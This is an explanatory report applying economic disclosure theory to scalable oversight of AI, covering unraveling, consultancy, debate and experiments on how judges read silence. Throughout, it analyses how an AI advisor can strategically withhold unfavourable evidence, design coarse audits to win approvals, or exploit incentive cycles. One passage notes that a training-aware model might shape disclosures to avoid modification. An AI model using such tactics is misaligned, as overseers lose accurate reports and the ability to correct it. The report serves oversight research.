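# When one AI advisor's verifiable disclosure is enough, and when an opposing advisor is needed

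## Background: an informed advisor, a judge, and facts that can be checked

Disclosure theory is the branch of economics that studies what an informed party, the advisor, will reveal to a less informed party, the judge, who has to make a decision. The advisor cares about the decision and may prefer a particular one. The judge reads what the advisor discloses and then decides. Most of the early work concerned sellers and buyers. AI safety researchers now face a similar problem, because people ask AI systems for assessments that they could not produce themselves, and training may have left the system preferring one verdict.

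One remedy is to make the advisor's facts checkable, so that it can withhold facts but cannot invent them. Another is to add an opponent, a second advisor who wants to move the judge's decision in the opposite direction. Opponents cost money and give the judge more to read, so it helps to know when checkable facts are enough on their own. The conditions for this are fairly exact and are easiest to state with a small example.

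### The software audit

An AI has audited a piece of software and knows its safety score, a whole number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Before the audit, all five scores were equally likely, and the judge knows this. The AI can prove the score, for example by handing over test results that anyone can reproduce, or it can stay silent. The judge then rates the software, trying to get as close as possible to the true score. The AI's reward rises with the rating, whatever the true score. The AI "wants" a high rating only in the sense that it picks whichever disclosure brings the highest one.

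Quadratic loss, the squared distance between the rating and the true score, measures how badly the judge does. A judge with no advice does best by giving a rating of 3, the average score. The squared errors are then 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, for an average loss of 2. A judge who learns the score has a loss of 0. Advice is useful to the extent that it brings the average loss below 2.

This report uses several terms from game theory. The state is the fact that matters to the decision but is unknown to the judge, which here is the score. Evidence is anything the advisor can show in some states but not in others. For example, a proof of 4 exists only when the score is 4. A strategy is a complete plan, which for the advisor specifies what to disclose at each of the five scores and for the judge specifies a rating for every possible disclosure, including silence. A belief is the probability the judge assigns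 to each score after seeing what the advisor disclosed. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, and the judge's beliefs correctly account for how the advisor behaves.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, wrote the definition out for a salesman and a buyer. Carried over to the audit, it has three conditions:

1. After every possible disclosure, the judge gives the rating that is best given the judge's belief.
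2. At every score, the AI chooses the disclosure that brings the highest rating among those open to it.
3. After any disclosure that the AI does make, the judge's belief matches the scores at which the AI makes it.

The word "every" in condition 1 excludes cases where the judge would ignore a proof. Suppose the judge plans to give a 3 whatever arrives, and the AI always stays silent. Neither gains by changing plans alone, since constant silence carries no information and a proof would not change the rating. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. But this one depends on the judge being willing to answer proof of a 5 with a rating of 3, which nobody who cared about accuracy would do. Milgrom set aside such equilibria as unnatural and used a stricter notion, sequential equilibrium, which the three conditions define. Under it, the judge has to take a proof seriously, so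 an AI with a score of 5 supplies one, and permanent silence is no longer an equilibrium.

### What the advisor is able to do

The audit as described is one of three standard models, which differ in what they let the advisor do.

Cheap talk consists of statements that nobody can check and that don't directly affect the speaker's payoff. If the AI could make only such statements, it could announce any score, true or false. A judge who believed it would hear "5" every time and suffer an average loss of 6, three times the loss with no advisor. A judge who expects this ignores the announcement and keeps a guess of 3.

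Talk is worthless here because the AI wants the top rating regardless of the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies conflicts that can be milder. In equilibrium, the advisor divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Suppose the AI wants a rating exactly one point above the true score. It can then credibly report whether the score is 1 or more than 1. The judge answers "1" with a rating of 1, and "more than 1" with 3.5, the average of the other four scores. When the true score is 1, the AI would like a 2, which is closer to 1 than to 3.5, so it admits the 1. When the true score is 2, the AI would like a 3, so it prefers the 3.5. The judge's average loss falls from 2 to 1. Finer reports would not be credible. If the judge also answered "2" with a rating of 2, the AI would say "2" when the true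 score was 1.

In verifiable disclosure, the advisor may stay silent or be vague but cannot state a falsehood undetected. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller with a one-ounce diamond. The seller can truthfully say nothing, or say that the stone weighs at least half an ounce, but cannot truthfully say that it weighs two ounces. In Milgrom's notation, a report can be any set of possible values that includes the true one. If the score is 4, the AI could report {4}, {3, 4, 5}, or {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, the last of which amounts to silence. The basic audit allows only the first and last of these. Grossman and Milgrom both concluded that such an advisor ends up revealing everything, through a chain of inferences that economists call unraveling.

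Their result depends heavily on what counts as "verifiable". Grossman had in mind facts that a third party can easily check after the sale, such as a diamond's weight or the number of oranges in a box. A doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers is too vague to check. The doctor's actual contribution to ulcer research doesn't qualify either, because explaining it could take four years of medical school. AI advice includes all three kinds of claim. Anyone can rerun a failing test, "the architecture is robust" is too vague to check, and a very long technical argument may be as hard to convey as the doctor's research. Milgrom made a stronger assumption, which he called an extreme form of verification. His buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can tell when the salesman is holding something back. The audit builds in this assumption,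 since the judge knows that the AI has a score.

AI tools rarely give users pure cheap talk or pure verifiable disclosure. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts as verifiable disclosure any AI output that makes it easier for users to check for themselves, such as a trace of where each claim came from. It warns that users come to trust a system more over repeated use because its output mixes cheap talk with verifiable disclosure. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a case between the two, in which the advisor can lie but incurs a cost for reports that stray far from the truth.

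In Bayesian persuasion, the third model, the advisor chooses how to gather or report evidence before knowing the facts, and is then bound by that choice. Economists call this commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) illustrates the model with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a court that convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. An investigation that always revealed the truth would yield 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the court convicts all 60, even though it knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

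The same trick doesn't help the AI in the basic audit. A judge who updates correctly gives an average rating of 3 under any design, so an AI whose reward is the rating gains nothing by choosing the design. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that the prosecutor gains because the court's action does not change in proportion to its belief. The AI can gain in the same way if the judge makes a yes-or-no decision instead of giving a rating, and approves the software only if its expected score is at least 4. Under full disclosure, the judge approves software that scores 4 or 5, which is 40% of the time. If the AI instead designs, in advance, a coarser audit that reports only whether the score is 3 or higher, the judge approves everything in that group, because the average of 3, 4 and 5 is exactly 4. Approvals rise to 60% and now include software that deserves a 3.

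The AI needs to control the test, but it does not also have to promise to publish the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that the outcome is the same if the advisor sees the result privately and may conceal it, as long as the judge knows which test the advisor chose and the advisor's messages are verifiable.

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) combine all three models into one. Their advisor announces a reporting plan, learns the state, and may then secretly revise the plan. The message the judge receives comes from the original plan with probability ρ and from the revised plan otherwise. At ρ = 0 the advisor has no commitment, so the model becomes cheap talk if the advisor can lie and verifiable disclosure if it cannot. At ρ = 1 it becomes Bayesian persuasion. In theory, commitment makes an advisor who can lie more informative and an advisor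 who cannot lie less informative. The yes-or-no audit is an example of the second effect, because the judge would learn the score from an AI that had it and could prove it, but learns less from an AI that designed the audit.

A judge can still learn only a limited amount from a committed advisor with the wrong goal. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) considered a list of yes-or-no facts. The human wants to guess each one correctly, and the AI wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. Even if the AI chooses the reporting scheme that is best for the human from among those that are best for itself, the human's payoff is at most 1.5 times what they would earn by guessing without advice. If the facts are statistically independent, the human gains nothing. Yachbes and Tardos also built a six-fact example in which the payoff rises by a factor of 39/31,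 or about 26%, so the largest possible gain is between about 26% and 50%.

### Consultancy and debate

AI researchers arrived at similar arrangements while looking for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. They call this problem scalable oversight, and they call a fixed procedure for addressing it an oversight protocol.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer before a judge, who can ask questions and then decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) credits the protocol to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Experimenters usually assign the answer and make it the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for. The AI in the audit is like a consultant who is always assigned to argue for a high rating, and the judge knows this. Consultancy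 also roughly matches everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate between two models. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose whatever the other leaves out. The paper gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice adds that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge might never have thought to ask about. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

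The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They also require that when a question is too large to show to the judge, the debaters reveal small pieces of it that are impossible to fake, which links debate to disclosure theory. Two models cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Adding an opponent therefore does not remove the need for checkable facts, at least on questions where the judge lacks the facts.

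*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares both protocols with direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without help. In the audit, a judge without help gives every program a 3.

### Why the number of advisors matters for AI

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human supervision is scarce and sometimes less capable than the system it supervises. It cites 2025 work on four oversight games, including debate, where oversight succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. Relying on a lone advisor can be particularly risky. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

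Adding an opponent requires a second model and a judge with the time to follow both sides, and Irving and colleagues already worried that there would not be enough human time to judge every debate. Debate also doesn't always help the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), its effect on weaker model judges ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. Where the conditions for unraveling hold, a developer could use a single advisor and avoid both the added work and the risk of lower accuracy.

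The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes the underlying question in its published research agenda. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI asks what information models will choose to reveal as they become more strategic, which strategies are best for the AI, how stable the resulting equilibria are, and whether better rules could draw out more information. It names cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and persuasion as possible sources of tools, and asks under what assumptions debate fails when the debaters choose strategically what to reveal. AISI also funds such work. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists a grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues for mechanism and information design, the economics of rules, incentives and information.

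The agenda also points out that a developer can change an AI's goals in response to what the AI has done, whereas economists normally take the advisor's goals as given. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and penalises the rest. In the cheap-talk audit, changing the AI's goal from the highest possible rating to a rating one point too high cut the judge's loss from 2 to 1, with no opponent and no proof. However, AISI notes that a model that is aware of being in training may have an incentive to avoid modification. It might then choose its disclosures to protect its goals, regardless of their effect on the rating. A judge who treats silence as bad news has to know which facts the advisor would prefer to hide, and with such a model the judge may not know.

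## Unraveling: why a lone advisor may reveal everything

When the judge knows which facts the advisor would rather hide, the judge can infer those facts from silence. In the audit, the AI wants a high rating and can either prove its score or stay silent. Suppose the judge first treats silence as uninformative and gives a silent AI a 3, the average score. An AI with a score of 4 or 5 then gets a higher rating by proving it. Only AIs with scores of 1, 2 or 3 stay silent, and those scores average 2, so the judge should give a silent AI a 2. But then an AI with a 3 does better by proving its score. That leaves scores of 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an AI with a 2 does better by proving its score too. Only a score of 1 remains, so the judge should give a silent AI a 1.

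The table follows this chain. It assumes that the AI stays silent when proof would bring the same rating.

| Judge's rating for silence | Scores the AI proves | Scores behind the silence | Their average | Judge's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row is an equilibrium. In the others, when the advisor stays silent, the judge rates the software higher than it deserves on average. The rows are steps in an argument, not events. In equilibrium, the judge rates the software 1 from the start if the advisor is silent.

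The argument doesn't depend on the scores being equally likely. Suppose the AI plans to stay silent at any group of two or more scores. The judge would answer silence with the group's average. The best score in the group is above that average, so an AI with that score would prove it instead of staying silent. For example, suppose 96% of software scored 5 and each of the other scores had a 1% chance. The judge would at first answer silence with a 4.9. But once the AI proves every 5, the remaining scores average 2.5, and the same reasoning repeats until the judge answers silence with a 1, as before.

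Milgrom gave a shorter proof, which he described as essentially Grossman's argument. The AI can always get a rating equal to its score by proving that score, so in equilibrium its rating is never lower. Each rating is the average of the scores that lead to a given disclosure, so the ratings across all five scores must average 3, as the scores do. Since the ratings are never below the scores and have the same average, each rating must equal the score.

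### Vague statements

Milgrom's proof also covers an AI that can make vague but true statements, such as "at least 2". Suppose the judge takes this to mean 3.5, the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5. An AI with a 4 or a 5 would prove its exact score instead, leaving 2 and 3, which average 2.5. An AI with a 3 would then prove its score too, so "at least 2" comes to mean 2. A sceptical judge reads every statement as the lowest score consistent with it. In Milgrom's example, a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that the product doesn't exceed the standard by much.

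With such a judge, the AI doesn't need exact proofs. An AI with a score of 4 gets a 4 for proving "at least 4" and can't gain by adding anything. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, showed that such one-sided proofs are enough for full disclosure when the advisor always wants a higher score.

But the AI must be able to prove claims that favor it. Suppose it can prove only that a score is *at most* some number. An AI that wants a high rating has no reason to volunteer this, and when the score is 5, it can't prove anything the judge doesn't already know. The AI stays silent at every score, the judge answers with a 3, and the loss stays at 2, as if there were no advisor. Software testing has a similar problem, because a test can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none.

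### The premises and where they enter

The proof depends on five premises.

*The advisor has the evidence, and the judge knows this.* The judge can then treat silence as a choice. If the AI might never have run the audit, it could be silent about software that deserves a 5. Milgrom suggested modelling this by letting the number of facts the salesman holds vary in a way the buyer cannot check, but he did not pursue the idea.

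*The advisor can prove every fact and fake none.* An AI with a 4 can prove that it has at least a 4, and an AI with a 2 cannot forge that proof, so the judge cannot rate the first AI below 4. When the evidence is coarser, unraveling reveals only what the evidence can prove. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of a job applicant whose degree proves skill but doesn't show whether the skill is in finance or accounting. Every applicant prefers the finance job to the accounting job, and either job to a rejection. In the equilibrium that is best for skilled applicants, the degree separates them from the unskilled, but they have only cheap talk to convey which skill they have, and accountants ask for the finance job half the time.

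The ban on faking can be relaxed in some settings. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies an advisor that gathers information privately and has a limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the judge is as sceptical as possible and still learns everything the advisor discovered.

*Disclosure does not reduce the AI's payoff.* At each step the AI compares the rating it would get with proof to the rating it would get by staying silent, and any penalty for proof favours silence. If proof reduces the AI's payoff by less than half a rating point, the chain still runs to the end. If the reduction is more than one point, full disclosure is impossible, because an AI with a 2 would rather accept a 1 for silence than prove the 2.

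*The judge knows which way the advisor leans.* Otherwise the judge can't tell which reading of silence is worst for the advisor. Suppose the AI is equally likely to want a high rating or a low one, and the judge doesn't know which. An AI that wants a high rating will reveal a score of 1 only if the judge answers silence with a 1, and an AI that wants a low rating will reveal a score of 5 only if the judge answers silence with a 5. The judge can't do both. If the AI can only prove its exact score or stay silent, the judge ends up answering silence with a 3. AIs that want high ratings then hide scores below 3, and AIs that want low ratings hide scores above 3. The judge's loss is 1, half of what it would be without advice.

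*The judge draws the inference and can act on it.* Every step after the first requires the judge to lower the rating for silence. A naive judge who keeps answering silence with a 3 stays in the first row of the table, with a loss of 1. So does a clever judge if a rule forbids holding silence against the AI.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and what the interested parties want. In the audit, one advisor already brings the judge's loss to zero, so an opponent could not reduce it further. But the judge has to know what kinds of fact the advisor might hold in order to notice that one is missing.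 Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone is generally not sufficient for a judge who lacks this sophistication or knowledge.

### When full disclosure is only one possible outcome

The rating task is easier for the judge because every improvement in the judge's belief raises the rating. A yes-or-no decision gives the AI less reason to be precise. Suppose again that the judge approves software only if its expected score is at least 4, and that the AI can make vague true statements. If the score is 3, 4 or 5, the AI says "at least 3", and the judge approves because those scores average 4. An AI with a score of 5 could prove it but would gain nothing, because the judge already approves. The outcome is the same as when the AI designed the audit in advance, although here the AI made no commitment.

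Full disclosure is an equilibrium here too. If the judge reads "at least 3" as a 3 and refuses approval, an AI with a 4 or a 5 has to make a stronger statement to get approved. How the judge reads vague statements determines which equilibrium occurs, so the judge has a reason to be sceptical even when the average looks good enough.

Wu shows that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the advisor can prove any true statement and always prefers a higher action, and if the judge has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further increase in the action is worth less to the judge than the one before. A judge with quadratic loss who can give any rating has diminishing marginal utility.

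### Advisors who want something other than the highest rating

Many advisors don't want the highest estimate they can get. A doctor who likes operating may still not want to operate on everyone. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) extended the unraveling result to advisors whose ideal decision varies with the facts. Its conditions include all the preferences allowed in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model.

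The AI that wants a rating exactly one point above the true score is one such advisor. It left the judge with a loss of 1 under cheap talk, but verifiable disclosure reduces that loss to 0. In any group of scores at which the AI might stay silent, the highest score is above the group's average. An AI with that score wants a rating that is higher still, so it supplies the proof.

The advisor's lean can even change direction. In Mathis's example, a doctor diagnoses a patient, who then decides how much surgery to authorise. Both want more surgery the worse the patient's condition. But the doctor wants less surgery than the patient does when the patient is fairly healthy, and more when the patient is fairly ill. The doctor is therefore tempted to make a fairly healthy patient seem healthier and a fairly ill patient seem sicker. The patient can deter this by reading a vague diagnosis as the least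 extreme condition consistent with it.

An AI that wants every rating to be as close to 3 as possible is harder to deal with. If the judge answers silence with a 1, the AI has nothing to gain by hiding any score, and full disclosure is an equilibrium. But if the judge answers silence with a 3, the AI stays silent at every score and the judge learns nothing. This is also an equilibrium, because the scores behind the silence do average 3, but the loss is 2 instead of 0. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, discuss a similar advisor, who would like to seem close to a social norm. Their sceptical judge assumes that a vague advisor is as far from the norm as the evidence allows.

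### Cycles in which each type wants to pass for another

Hagenbach and colleagues developed a general test for whether scepticism can work. Economists say that an advisor has a different "type" for each fact it might privately know, so the audit has five types. In the test, an arrow runs from one type to another if an advisor of the first type would gain by being mistaken for the second. The paper calls these arrows the masquerade relation. A worst-case type of a group is a member that no other member wants to pass for. If the judge attributes every vague statement to a worst-case type among those able to make it, an advisor never gains by being vague. In the original audit, all the arrows run from lower scores to higher ones, so the worst-case type is always the one with the lowest score.

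Every group has a worst-case type exactly when the arrows contain no cycle. To see why, we can start with any type in a finite group, move to another member that wants to pass for it, and repeat. Without cycles, we never return to a type we have already visited, so we must eventually reach one that no member wants to pass for. Hagenbach and colleagues proved that, when there are no cycles, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the evidence gives each type its own statement that rules out all the types that want to pass for it.

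Cycles are common in competitive settings. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) describes a phone company that has privately decided whether to enter the tablet market. If it plans to enter, it wants its rival to think it won't, so that the rival doesn't prepare. If it plans to stay out, it wants the rival to expect an entry and spend money on tablets instead of phones.

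Full disclosure can fail when the AI's incentives form a cycle, as in this example with three types. An AI knows which of three modules, A, B or C, contains a serious flaw, and can either prove it or stay silent. The judge can repair only one module, and gets 3 points for repairing the right one and 0 otherwise. The AI gets 3 points if the judge repairs B when the flaw is in A, C when it is in B, or A when it is in C, and 0 otherwise. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet used these payoffs in one of their games, with pairs of coloured cards in place of modules.

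Under full disclosure, the judge always repairs the right module and the AI always gets 0. This is an equilibrium only if the AI can never get more than 0 by staying silent. If the judge takes silence to mean the flaw is in A and repairs A, an AI that knows the flaw is in C gains 3 points by staying silent. If the judge repairs B instead, the AI gains from silence when the flaw is in A, and if the judge repairs C, it gains when the flaw is in B.

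Mixed beliefs don't solve the problem, because a judge who thinks all three modules are equally likely to be flawed still has to repair one. If the judge picks at random, silence earns the AI an average of 1 point wherever the flaw is. Whatever probabilities the judge assigns, there is some module the judge might repair, and the AI wants that repair in one of the three states, so no belief about silence can support full disclosure.

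The result changes if the judge has a fourth option, withdrawing the software altogether, which is worth 2 points to the judge and −1 to the AI wherever the flaw is. A judge who knows where the flaw is will still repair it, for 3 points. A judge who thinks the three modules equally likely expects only 1 point from a repair, and so withdraws the software. The AI now loses a point by staying silent, and full disclosure is an equilibrium again. This equilibrium requires the judge to be uncertain after silence, because a judge who felt certain about one module would repair it, and the AI would then gain from silence when the flaw was in another module. Any belief that gives no module a probability above two thirds is uncertain enough.

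Hagenbach and colleagues analysed a case of this kind in which the advisor knows which of two policies is right for the judge and secretly favours one of them. The judge can adopt either policy or keep the status quo. Full disclosure is an equilibrium only if the judge likes the status quo at least as much as a random choice between the policies, and the advisor likes the status quo less than either policy. A judge overseeing an AI might similarly be able to discard the AI's work, but this would deter withholding only if the AI prefers disclosure to having its work discarded.

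Judges choosing between two options lack such a fallback. Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, studied such judges when the advisor's preferences make full disclosure impossible. In any equilibrium, the advisor can hide some of the unfavourable facts, but not everything if its interests conflict with the judge's often enough.

A cycle also does no harm if the advisor can't make a statement that isolates it. In another of Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's games, the advisor holds two cards, each yellow or blue, and can show both, one or neither. An advisor with two yellow cards wants to pass for one with two blue cards, and vice versa. An advisor with one card of each colour wants the judge to know it. The judge can respond to silence by guessing one of each, which gives the other two types nothing, so full disclosure is an equilibrium despite the cycle. If the advisor could also prove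 that both cards have the same colour without revealing which, the judge would have to guess yellow or blue. One of the two types would then profit from making that statement, and full disclosure would break down.

### How much reasoning the judge has to do

The unraveling argument seems to require a lot of thought. With scores from 1 to 5, the judge has to revise the rating for silence three times to reach 1. With equally likely scores from 1 to 100 it takes seven revisions, and from 1 to 1,000 it takes ten. Each time, the judge has to work out which scores the AI would now prove and average the rest. The AI also has to expect the judge to do this. If it expects the judge to stop early, it will withhold its lower scores.

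But a judge can reach the same result by always assuming the worst that the statement allows. This rule requires no averages and no knowledge of how common each score is. The AI then only has to compare the rating that its proof would bring with the lowest score consistent with saying less. The judge also has no reason to drop the rule later, since in equilibrium it leads to the right rating every time. Even a judge who reasons only part of the way gets most of the benefit. In the audit, the first revision alone cuts the loss from 1 to 0.2.

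Hagenbach and Perez-Richet studied another way to reason without calculating probabilities, in which players discard an option if its best outcome is no better than the worst outcome of some alternative. In the audit, an AI with a 5 can only lose by staying silent, so it supplies proof. The judge can then rule out a 5 if the AI is silent, which puts an AI with a 4 in the same position, and so on down the scale. In their card games, which have only two payoff levels, this reasoning leads to full disclosure when there is no cycle and only one type wants to pass for another. With two such types, it also allows other outcomes.

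In games where the arrows point in different directions, the judge must know them to apply the simple rule, because they determine what "the worst" is. The rule can also cause large errors if the AI has nothing to disclose. Suppose the AI is silent only because it never obtained the audit results. A judge who assumes the worst then gives every program a 1. The squared errors are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, for an average loss of 6, which is three times the loss of a judge who reads nothing into the silence.

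## Do judges read silence as bad news? Experiments with one advisor

Unraveling depends on the judge giving silence the lowest possible rating. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this. Their game is almost identical to the software audit, except that a secret number from 1 to 5 replaces the safety score, and the judge guesses it in half-point steps.

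The main sessions, at Harvard Business School, had 324 participants, who each played 45 rounds with anonymous, randomly changing partners. A judge whose guess missed by a distance d earned 110 − 20d^1.4 units, or 110 for an exact guess, 90 for a miss of one and about 57 for a miss of two. The advisor's payoff followed the same formula, with d as the distance from the judge's guess to 5. Judges read in the instructions that a blank message could only mean the advisor had chosen not to report, so they had no reason to think the advisor didn't know the number.

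Jin and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. In one, 114 people kept the same role throughout and got no feedback on the results of each round. In another, 120 people switched roles at random, also without feedback. The remaining 90 switched roles and saw the secret number, the guess and their own payoff after every round.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
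|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s disclosed | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Share of 2s disclosed | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Share of 3s disclosed | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Share of 4s disclosed | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Share of 5s disclosed | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average of withheld numbers | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Across the three groups, advisors disclosed 11.0% of 1s, 44.5% of 2s, more than 80% of 3s and more than 90% of 4s and 5s. In theory, advisors disclose every number above 1, and judges guess 1 when an advisor stays silent. In the experiments, judges without feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average after silence. They partly treated silence as bad news, since they would have guessed 3 if they had inferred nothing from it, but they still overestimated the withheld numbers by about half a point. Guessing 1 would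 have been too low, because advisors also withheld some higher numbers. In the fixed-role group, the most profitable guess was about 1.6.

### What advisors and judges expected

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked participants what they thought the other side had been doing. Advisors without feedback estimated that judges guessed 2.27 (fixed roles) or 2.14 (changing roles) after silence, close to the actual averages of 2.24 and 2.28. In more than 85% of decisions, advisors disclosed numbers above the guess they expected and withheld numbers below it.

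Withholding a 2 was a good response to judges' mistakes, because an advisor could expect silence to bring a guess of 2.25. Without feedback, advisors still disclosed more than 40% of their 2s, even though withholding all of them would have earned more on average.

Judges were less accurate about advisors. Those without feedback thought advisors disclosed about 27% of 2s, when they actually disclosed about 42%, and also underestimated how often advisors disclosed 3s. A judge who thinks advisors hide middling numbers more often than they do will overestimate the number behind an advisor's silence. Judges whose stated beliefs implied a higher average withheld number did guess higher, by about 0.7 points for each one-point difference.

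Larger rewards didn't clearly help judges. When Jin and colleagues repeated the decision at ten times the stakes, judges fell about 9% short of the highest payoff they could expect, down from 10.5%, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Advisors' losses fell from about 5.5% to 3.4%.

Judges also overestimated withheld numbers on a longer scale, from 1 to 10. In those sessions, which had 84 participants, the withheld numbers averaged 2.62 and judges guessed 3.42. Another 212 participants at New York University played the original game without feedback. Judges there overestimated withheld numbers by 0.45, close to the 0.48 in the comparable group at Harvard.

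### What feedback repairs

Judges who saw the result of every round improved a lot. In the last 15 rounds, they guessed 1.50 on average when the advisor stayed silent, close to the true average of 1.46. Judges without feedback still overestimated by about 0.6 points in the fixed-role group and 0.4 points in the group that changed roles. Advisors adapted to the tougher judges, and in the last five rounds with feedback they disclosed every 3 and two thirds of the 2s.

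Judges with feedback learned by correcting particular errors. After guessing too high, they lowered their next guess about silence by 0.4 to 0.5 points more than judges in the fixed-role group did. But they don't seem to have fully learned why silence called for a lower guess. They still believed that advisors disclosed only 32% of 2s, when the true figure was 50%. No other group made a larger error on this question. These stated beliefs should be treated with some caution because Jin and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy on them.

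Less direct kinds of experience had little effect. Without feedback, judges who had also played as advisors guessed no lower than those who had not. Statistics about past play didn't help either. Jin and colleagues showed the participants who had switched roles how often advisors had disclosed and withheld each number, then had them play five more rounds. The average guess after silence rose from 2.13 to 2.17 in the group without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 in the group with it, and neither change was statistically significant. An earlier summary of the project on VoxEU had reported that such statistics improved guesses and raised disclosure. It recommended them as a practical way to educate consumers, but the later data don't support that advice.

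A judge therefore seems to need prompt feedback on individual cases. Jin and colleagues contrast the crunchiness of a cereal, which a buyer learns by eating it, with the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, which a diner may never learn. Similarly, a software buyer soon notices daily crashes but may never hear about a rare security flaw.

### Markets that did unravel

Some laboratory tests before *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* came closer to the theory. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) set up markets in which sellers knew the quality of an item and could either reveal it or make buyers bid blind, a practice from the film industry. A model in which buyers "assume the worst" predicted behaviour well, though the markets reached that outcome only gradually, as both the prices and the quality of blind items unraveled. According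 to Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, the markets ran for 16 to 22 rounds and disclosure remained incomplete.

It isn't obvious why these markets did better. In an auction the highest bidder sets the price, so a few naive buyers should be enough to make silence profitable. Buyers who overpaid may have learned from it, as the judges with feedback did. Jin and colleagues also caution that auctions introduce their own biases, which makes the results hard to compare with those of a single judge making a guess.

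Film audiences seem to behave more like the judges in the single-judge experiments. Studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until its release, and they do so more often with weaker films. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that audiences don't fully infer that such films tend to be worse.

### Vague statements and unwelcome conclusions

In the experiments described so far, advisors who disclosed had to be exact. Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic reasoning in persuasion games*, let sellers make vague but true statements about quality, and found that both sides reasoned fairly well. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet also allowed partial disclosure in their card games. Advisors disclosed everything when their interests matched the judge's, and were vague otherwise. In games where the types formed a cycle, each wanting to pass for the next, judges earned less and advisors earned more than in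 games without one, as the theory would suggest.

Hagenbach and Saucet (2025), in *Motivated Skepticism*, asked whether judges are less sceptical when scepticism leads to a conclusion they dislike. An advisor saw a number from 1 to 5 and could report any range of consecutive numbers that contained it. In half of the sessions, the number was the judge's rank among five people on an intelligence test, with 1 as the best rank. In the other half, it was the rank of an arbitrary integer that the computer had assigned to the judge. Judges knew that advisors didn't know what the number meant. Some advisors earned more when the judge guessed a high number, others when the judge guessed a low one.

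When an advisor wants a low guess about an intelligence rank, a sceptical judge has to read "between 1 and 3" as 3. That is the least flattering of the three ranks, so the judge has a reason to avoid the sceptical reading.

Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1. A guess scored 0 if the judge read the vague statement in the way most favourable to the advisor, and 1 if the judge assumed the worst. A judge who always picked the middle of the range would score 0.5. The averages below come from 2,000 games with 200 judges and no feedback.

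| Advisor's goal | Arbitrary rank | Intelligence rank |
|---|---|---|
| High guess (scepticism flatters the judge) | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Low guess (scepticism is unflattering) | 0.58 | 0.47 |

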